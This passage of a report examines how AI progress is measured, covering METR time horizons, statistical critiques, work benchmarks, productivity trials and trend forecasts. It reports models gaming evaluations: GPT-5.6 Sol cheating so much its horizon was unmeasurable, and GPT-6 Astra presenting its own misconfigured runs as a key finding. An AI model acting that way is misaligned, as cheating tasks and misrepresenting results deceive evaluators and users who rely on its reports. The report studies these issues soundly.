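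Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure would make Sol roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion can't count as evidence that the trend continued, because it relied partly on the trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

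The case also makes horizons harder to compare across developers. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two equally skilled models could therefore get different horizons under METR's usual rule because one had learned to follow instructions more closely. That difference matters to a customer who wants the work done properly, but when the goal is to estimate how dangerous a model could be, the usual rule may make the model look weaker than it is.

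### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The article also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, at which the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. With the 131-day doubling time from January, it would grow about sevenfold.

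Faster progress may not explain all of that difference. In January, changing the tasks shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth, and METR has now changed the tasks again. The lengths of the new tasks are also at least partly estimates, because very few people will spend weeks on a test problem to be timed. There is strong evidence that models can now do much longer tasks than they could in early 2026, but the exact rate of progress is less certain.

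The update also included work that calls for judgement. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work than to coding or mathematics, because it may take months to find out whether, for example, a choice of research direction was good. METR wanted to know how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that calls for judgement, because automating AI research would require both kinds of work.

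In one of these tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

In the test of designing AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful. According to Newsroom America, METR still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design could barely meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use. Faisal gives a harsher account, in which no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgement. METR's own rating is probably the best guide, and it suggests that models went from poor to marginal within a year.

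These results don't produce a time horizon. Before METR can ask how long a person takes to design an evaluation, it needs experts to agree on whether a design is good enough. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Whether longer tasks are harder

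METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's public data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can rise quickly over some task lengths and slowly over others, but it can't fall, so a longer task can't be easier on average than a shorter one. All the models share *f*, but each has its own *a*.

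The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Under METR's straight-line assumption, with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 3-minute horizon should succeed on about 12% of 30-minute tasks. If the 30-minute tasks are barely harder, it will succeed on nearly half of them, and a slight improvement will move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that this jump is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

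METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That 15-fold increase is about four doublings, most of them in the flat region. The increase in task length was real, but it probably required less improvement in the models than another 15-fold increase would later on.

Nguyen and Fithian also built a more detailed version, in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. They compared methods by fitting each one to part of the data and using it to predict the rest. Their versions generally predicted better than METR's approach. None of the earlier critiques they knew of, including 2026 essays by Witkin and Lewis, fully claimed to offer a better way to estimate the horizons.

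Across the whole range of task lengths, they found that human time was still a good guide to difficulty, and they did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. The method doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so it doesn't build in that growth. They recommend publishing a plot of human time against AI difficulty alongside the horizons, especially when a suite gains longer tasks. If difficulty barely increased between, say, 20 and 60 hours of human time, horizons would rise very quickly for a while, and without the plot readers could mistake the rise for a sudden leap in ability.

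Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that equal steps on any measure of AI capability may not be equal improvements, a problem already described for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The flat region is a good example. Hours are equal units, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

### Errors in the times and the curve

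Even if human time is a good guide to difficulty, METR's recorded times may be wrong. In a March 2026 note on the method's limits, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of lengths that were estimated rather than timed were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty.

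These errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam are more likely to have been lucky. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a correction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

The shape of METR's curve also distorts the horizons. Models sometimes fail at very easy tasks, and the curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting the curve to them makes all of it shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

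METR had already corrected one mistake of this kind in early March 2026, when it removed an unnecessary penalty on steep curves from its software. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note also includes a version with a single slope for all models, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian used that version as their point of comparison.

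A few tasks can also have a large effect on the estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR considered the scores legitimate. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

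Later that year, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

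The doubling time is more reliable because it doesn't change if every task's length is wrong by the same factor. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, the horizon rises from 2.3 hours to about 37, which is still four doublings.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If so, a task recorded at 16 hours might take a typical professional 32. The task length that the same models can handle would then have doubled five times in 16 months, or once every 3.2 months. If the lengths of the longest tasks were instead overestimated, the true doubling time would be longer than the measured one.

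METR normally averages only the times of people who completed the task, and counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are for the average professional. But an expert who already knew the project would be faster than METR's newcomers, so whether the recorded times are too short or too long depends on which people the AI is supposed to match.

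ErnestScribbler's result suggests that the growth rate is robust to errors in the human times, but it doesn't cover the choice of tasks, which changed METR's doubling time by more than 10% in January. Even so, the evidence for rapid exponential growth is much better than the evidence for any particular model's horizon. A reported horizon of 16 hours for one model and 12 hours for another is weak evidence that the first is better, unless both attempted the same tasks and the gap is larger than the errors the two estimates share.

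### Time horizons in other fields

Horizons also depend on the field. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends outside its usual tasks, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. For example, a system with a 10-hour horizon in software could have a 6-minute horizon in a field where horizons are 100 times shorter.

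Part of the reason is that each of METR's tasks is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. In the original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Later work found that the agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass all its tests and still be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain.

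These differences are probably large inside AI companies too. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, horizons derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

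## Checking benchmark results against real work

Naam's ratio compares tasks that designers chose for a test with tasks that researchers wanted done, and test tasks are usually easier in ways that have little to do with their length. Designers need to run a benchmark quickly and often. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that this restricts them to "clean" tasks with a definite end. A request at work may be a single line, and whoever receives it has to find out which spreadsheet is current, remember what the client disliked last time and judge how polished the result needs to be. A manager or client then decides whether the result is good enough, often by unwritten standards.

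ShellBench, a benchmark that the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, keeps some of the mess of real work. It has 100 everyday tasks, each with a short request and a realistic workspace of emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents using the leading models failed to fully complete about four tasks in ten. To find out how much of the difficulty comes from the mess, the designers would have to rerun the same tasks with full instructions and tidy folders.

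AI performance also depends on which tools a task requires. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons for visual computer use were 40–100 times shorter than its headline ones, though a person who can use a spreadsheet can usually also click through a website. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, so the weakness was more like a delay than a permanent limit.

### Grading AI by an employer's standard

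One way to avoid these problems is to give AI real work from an organisation and grade the results as a manager would. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried this with three of Epoch's own tasks, spending 30–60 minutes on each.

Ho first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still preferred to start over. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that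 would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

By October, Epoch AI had turned this into a larger test. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe six models working on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results with a rubric, a list of requirements they would also apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) nevertheless count every task as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

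The requirements the models missed were often the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement, much as METR found in its own tests of judgement.

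A model can get a fairly high rubric score without producing any acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, the figure is about 14%, and at 95% it is about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that acceptable work could stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

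In November, Hong tested newer models and again found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that use AI judges.

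The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how Epoch AI maintains its list. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If staff keep removing tasks that AI can do, the pass rate will stay near zero however much the models improve. A count of removed tasks would measure progress better. The test is also small, and one research organisation's work doesn't represent the whole economy.

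### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several larger benchmarks use tasks that somebody would pay for, and their results suggest very different levels of AI ability. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's version, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare the AI's document or slide deck with a human expert's without knowing which is which. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better, yet AI's effects on the economy were still muted.

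The same generation of models failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. Its projects are whole jobs from freelance platforms, each with the client's original brief and the work that a freelancer delivered. People judge whether the AI's result meets the professional standard of the freelancer's work. At launch in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026.

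That may have changed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a large gain for Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's published results and treats it as enough evidence that the model can do tasks that no AI could do before. The older Claude Opus 5.5 still did better on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval and on AA-Briefcase, where a judge assesses the finished document. So even among tests of paid work, which model scores higher can depend on the test.

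GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can produce such different results because their tasks and scoring differ. A GDPval task usually calls for one document and comes with the materials, while a freelance project may need several kinds of file, specialised software and days of work. GDPval uses blind comparisons, in which a typical expert would win only about half the time against another expert, so parity means 50%. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's delivered work is the standard, so it passes by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief might fail fairly often, but the benchmark has no such human score to compare with the 2.5%.

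Preparing paid work carefully for a benchmark can also make it easier than it was for the person who first did it. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* examines how designers build these tests. For one set of tasks assembled by freelancers, reviewers checked that the instructions and materials were complete, which few clients do. A test can also be too easy in one respect and too hard in another. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, includes many irrelevant files to make the setting more realistic, but about 90% of its tasks call for a text answer, and its designers used language models to make tasks harder.

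Designers can also choose fields where success would be especially valuable. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect most early AI revenue to come from a few such fields. Their benchmark covers 11 of them, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. The score is useful for comparing frontier models, but it doesn't measure the share of the economy that AI can automate.

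In a much broader study, Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 3,000 tasks from workers in the relevant jobs. They examined whether AI masters small groups of tasks suddenly or improves gradually at many tasks together, and found strong evidence of gradual improvement. Performance was high and rising rapidly across a wide range of tasks. The study includes only tasks that can be done in text, so it leaves out much of what makes freelance projects hard.

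### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can compare automatic scores with human acceptance most directly in software. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, models repair real faults in open-source programs, and a repair counts as correct if the program then passes its tests. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such programs, to review AI-written repairs as they would review a contributor's work. METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

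The maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human repairs, which the projects had already accepted. METR's estimate of one half adjusts for this. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models, because a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise, and the models did not. Some of the rejected repairs needed only small changes. The result is therefore evidence that a 70% benchmark score doesn't mean 70% of repairs are ready to use. It is weaker evidence that the models couldn't have produced acceptable code.

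### What AI does to programmers' output

Whether imperfect code is useful depends on how long it takes people to fix it. METR measured this directly in a 2025 trial, in which AI tools made developers 19% slower. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size was uncertain.

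METR repeated its trial with newer tools and 57 developers, and described the problems it ran into in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Among developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it.

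Leaving out tasks where AI helps most probably hid some of its benefit in METR's data. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference on the rest. If the developer submits all ten, the average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the saving on the remaining six is only about 8%. METR thought that developers had probably become faster with AI since early 2025, but that its data were poor evidence of how much.

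Two later studies used records from ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but developers can also raise that count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the firm later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality, though code can be poor without being bad enough to reverse.

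Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. The gap between coding and releases would be expected if writing code is only part of making a product, since developers also have to decide what to build, review it and fix what goes wrong. For example, if coding took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, with nothing else changing, developers could make about 30% more releases. The downloads are harder to interpret, since people don't necessarily want more software just because it is easier to make.

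These studies measure how much AI helps a person, while Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index measure what AI can finish alone. The time an agent saves also depends on how easily people can find and correct its errors, so an agent that fails every task by an employer's standard can still save the employer time, and one that passes many tests can save none.

### Tasks that researchers delegate

AI developers' internal data come closest to measuring how agents perform unaided under ordinary conditions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours,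 the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI had described its method for such measurements in a September post with the same main title. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session, and OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. These could be the tasks that are hardest to judge, so the remaining ones may be more clear-cut than the researchers' work as a whole. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the new figures shouldn't be combined with the September ones to make a longer trend.

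When agents have an unaided success rate of 46%, some of the other 54% of tasks may still have succeeded with human help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, researchers and agents together finished over 70% of those tasks, twice their unaided rate. Udinmwen (2026), in an article for the technology site TechRadar, misses this distinction when describing agents as failing 75% of one kind of coding task. OpenAI reported that agents succeeded without intervention 25% of the time, and some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded after a single comment from a researcher.

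That 25% was for writing code to run and serve trained models. For monitoring training runs for problems, the rate was 79%. With a difference this large, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in what agents can do. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, the same agents would finish about 30% of tasks unaided when monitoring made up 10% of the tasks, and about 47% when it made up 40%. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because a four-hour monitoring task and a four-hour coding task go into the same group.

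The success rate can also hide progress, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work, which can keep the rate flat or even lower it. OpenAI saw signs of this in September, when it reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. But researchers also learn which tasks agents are good at and stop handing over the others, which can raise the rate even if the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Because researchers were becoming more ambitious, a doubling in seven months probably reflects a good deal of real improvement, but the exact amount is unknown. Testing new agents on a fixed sample of March's tasks would measure it better.

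### Thirty-three times shorter

Naam uses these figures, along with similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam compares two horizons at 80% success. One comes from companies' internal work. The other is the horizon that METR's tests would be expected to give, estimated from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For matched models, the ratio between the two horizons is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

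Naam also compares the internal figures with the best converted horizon on 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because they don't compare one model's test results with another model's daily work. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If so, the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening, and forecasts that rely on the benchmark trend overestimate how fast capabilities will grow.

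Critics first question the conversion from many benchmarks to one index, and from that index to a time horizon. METR's own measurements had also become unreliable for the longest horizons. But an error in the index alone is unlikely to explain the gap. When Epoch AI launched the index, METR's time horizon doubled with roughly every 5 points. At that rate, a 33-fold error would require the index to be wrong by about 25 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A more serious worry is that the relation between the index and the time horizon could have changed since then.

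METR's direct results don't depend on the conversion. In March, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a little over an hour, about five times the 12 minutes implied for newer models at OpenAI. This comparison spans two companies, but it suggests a substantial gap would remain even if the conversion were much too generous.

Another reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to reproduce a result that was only noise. METR keeps only tasks that people can do, or that it has good reason to think they can. Impossible tasks especially affect an 80% horizon, because they can keep the success rate below 80% even on short tasks.

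OpenAI's published rates are enough for a rough check. If about three hours is typical of the first group (the geometric midpoint is 2.8) and twice that is typical of the second, a curve like METR's drawn through the two rates gives the horizons in the table. Each of the last two rows changes one assumption.

| Data and assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March, as reported | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
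| October, as reported | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, with 32% instead of 35% on the longer tasks | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes |
| October, if a quarter of the tasks were impossible | 4.8 hours | 58 minutes |

Two data points are too few for a good estimate, but the October result of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The result is also fragile, because lowering one success rate by three percentage points makes the curve steeper and almost doubles the 80% horizon, while hardly changing the 50% horizon. If a quarter of the tasks in each group were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 3.5 times as long, and a ratio of 33 would fall to about 9. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share, but a quarter seems high, so impossible tasks probably explain some of the gap, but less than half.

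Naam's choice of the 80% horizon also affects the claim that real work is falling behind. On these curves, the 80% horizon barely grew between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's January estimate of the doubling time on its own tests was 131 days, or a little over four months. At 50%, then, growth inside OpenAI looks fairly similar to growth on the benchmark. Naam's choice is still reasonable for a manager who wants to hand over a task without checking on it, because that manager cares more about reliability than about what AI can do half the time.

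The gap may be smaller at 50% as well. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, about five times the 2.2 hours in the table. If METR discards the attempts in which Sol cheated, its horizon is 71 hours, and the ratio is back to 32. The usual rule seems the better match, since a researcher can't use a result that an agent got by cheating. But Sol's horizon is very uncertain under either rule, and OpenAI's researchers were probably using a mixture of models.

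The third reply is that developers differ and Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises Anthropic for removing the most compelling evidence from METR's report on the company's research. Epoch AI's November test partly supports this reply, since Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on real tasks despite their similar index scores. An index can therefore predict real work better for one company's models than for another's. But Fable 5.2 still failed every task by the employee standard, and a lead large enough to cancel a 33-fold gap would probably have shown up in that test. Google's similar ratio also makes it less likely that OpenAI is unusual, although an error in Naam's conversion would affect both companies' ratios.

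The internal figures are also biased. Nobody interrupts an agent during METR's tests, but in internal use a researcher who is watching may step in when the agent would have recovered without help. The task then no longer counts as unaided, even if the result is good. Conversely, a researcher may have spent an hour explaining the task before the agent started, and success rates don't count that time.

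Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to the work a company can hand over and leave alone. The gap is probably several-fold at 50% success and larger at 80%, but the data don't support a ratio as precise as 33. METR's charts aren't wrong about the tasks it tests, and METR had warned that horizons on other tasks could be shorter by orders of magnitude. To predict when AI will do a particular job, forecasters need to start from a horizon measured on that job. A lower starting horizon matters less if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks. At one doubling every five months, a 33-fold gap would take a little over two years to close. If real-work horizons at 80% success are growing as slowly as the two curves suggest, it would take roughly eight to ten years.

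## Fitting a trend and extending it

Both estimates assume that a growth rate measured over a few months will last for years. In a long forecast, the rate usually matters more than the starting point. If the best horizon is half of what METR measured, the predicted date is later by one doubling time, or a few months. If horizons double half as fast as expected, the wait is twice as long.

The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a horizon as the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one, instead of the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere, and this definition gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 840,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 36 minutes. The same change would move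 the estimated date for AI to reach human level only from early to late 2026.

### Choosing the scale, the models and the period

A forecaster first chooses a measure and a scale. Forecasters plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need this conversion because its leading scores already rise roughly in a straight line. The same progress can therefore be called "exponential" or "linear", depending on the measure. Lewis's objection that equal steps may not be equal improvements applies to both measures, but forecasters can still predict the measure itself. They can fit the trend on whichever scale makes the past simplest, then convert the answer back.

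Researchers also have to choose which models to include. Most trends are fitted only to models that set a record when they came out, because researchers want to predict the best system available. But records depend on which models were tested. METR warns against treating its list as complete, and in May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which was then among the top models on the ECI.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the period used. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. Using a long period averages out luck in individual measurements but includes years when developers built models differently. An estimate from a short period is more up to date, but a single unusual model can change it a lot.

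The forecaster then fits several curves, checks how well each predicts the performance of models it wasn't fitted to, and extends the best ones with an error range.

### One horizon and three growth rates

METR's January 2026 data give a simple case. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. If horizons keep doubling at a fixed rate, then

future horizon = 320 minutes × 2<sup>(days elapsed / doubling time)</sup>.

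METR calculated three doubling times for the horizon: 196.5 days from the whole record since 2019, 130.8 days from models since 2023, and 88.6 days from models since 2024. For the first, METR had to use results from its old task suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Extending the trends by 365 days gives about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings, so the predicted horizons for November 2026 are 19, 37 and 93 hours.

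Several newer models can now be used to test these trends. The table compares METR's result for each model with what each trend predicted for the month of its release, both in hours.

| Model | 196.5 days | 130.8 days | 88.6 days | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7 | 8 | 9 | About 12 (5.3–66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 12 | 18 | 32 | 11.3 (5–40) or 71 (13–11,400) |
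| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 | 24 | 48 | About a work week |

Opus 4.6 exceeded all three predictions, but its interval includes them. Sol matches the slowest trend if cheating counts as failure and far exceeds the fastest if METR discards those attempts. The figure for Astra, a 40-hour work week, comes from Faisal's second-hand account of METR's November results. It is closer to the fastest trend than to the middle one, which predicted only 24 hours for early September, when Astra came out. The figure is close to the middle trend only if it is dated to late November, when that trend predicted 37 hours. METR had also changed its tasks by the time of the November results.

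Overall, the slowest trend has been the least accurate, which suggests that growth before 2023 is a poor guide to recent growth. The measurements are too uncertain to show which of the other two trends is more accurate.

An error range should include at least the uncertainty in the starting horizon and in the doubling time. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which would change the 37-hour prediction to between 20 and 84 hours. Its interval for the 130.8-day doubling time ran from 107 to 161 days, which would give between 26 and 57 hours, with the shorter doubling time giving the higher figure. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 16 to 85 hours. That is almost as wide as the gap between the slowest and fastest trends, and it still assumes that the doubling time won't change.

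To predict a date instead, the forecaster solves the same equation for time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is about five doublings from 320 minutes. The three trends reach that length in February 2027, September 2027 and July 2028. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's original study, gives a range of 2027–2031 for month-long tasks.

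### Why different curves fit the same past

All three forecasts assume exponential growth, but other curves can look almost the same for years. An S-shaped curve starts out nearly exponential because its ceiling has little effect at first. A faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, also looks exponential if its doubling time shrinks slowly.

The invented horizons below, in hours, agree exactly today and two years ago.

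| Curve | Two years ago | One year ago | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, with a ceiling of 200 hours | 0.25 | 2.1 | 16 | 84 | 172 |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 0.25 | 2.0 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 0.25 | 1.7 | 16 | 234 | 6,700 |

The three curves' values for one year ago differ by less than half an hour. METR's intervals often extend to half or double the estimate, so no realistic measurement from that year could show which curve was right. The highest prediction for two years from now is almost 40 times the lowest. The third curve reaches infinity after about five and a half years, which can't literally happen but could represent a system that can do tasks of any length.

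In its original study, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. METR rejects an S-shaped fit because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling a lot. The second reason is stronger. In the example, raising the ceiling from 200 to 2,000 hours changes the horizon for one year ago by only about four minutes, but raises the one for two years from now from 172 to 684 hours. The lack of a slowdown so far shows that a ceiling isn't close, but is very weak evidence about whether one exists.

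*AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential trend steep enough to test quickly. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, compared it with GPT-5. The trend put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, and the best score was about 75%. The commenters were right to doubt the four-hour prediction, since Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. But this rules out only that steep curve, because a trend that speeds up more gently would have passed the same test.

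### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested rival curves more systematically. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the data back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which combines results on individual questions from FrontierMath, competition problems and other tests;
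- an index based on WeirdML.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | How progress changes over time |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One constant rate for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant rate that may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Speeds up, but by less and less |
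| Quadratic | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | Speeds up as a power of time |
| Exponential | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Reaches infinity at a definite date |

The horizons were already expressed as logarithms, so a straight line means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows much faster than exponentially.

A flexible curve can match old data well by fitting the noise, so Epoch AI tested each curve on its predictions. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison until no models were left. This procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, mimics a forecaster who updates after every release. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months, a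 period Epoch AI chose in advance.

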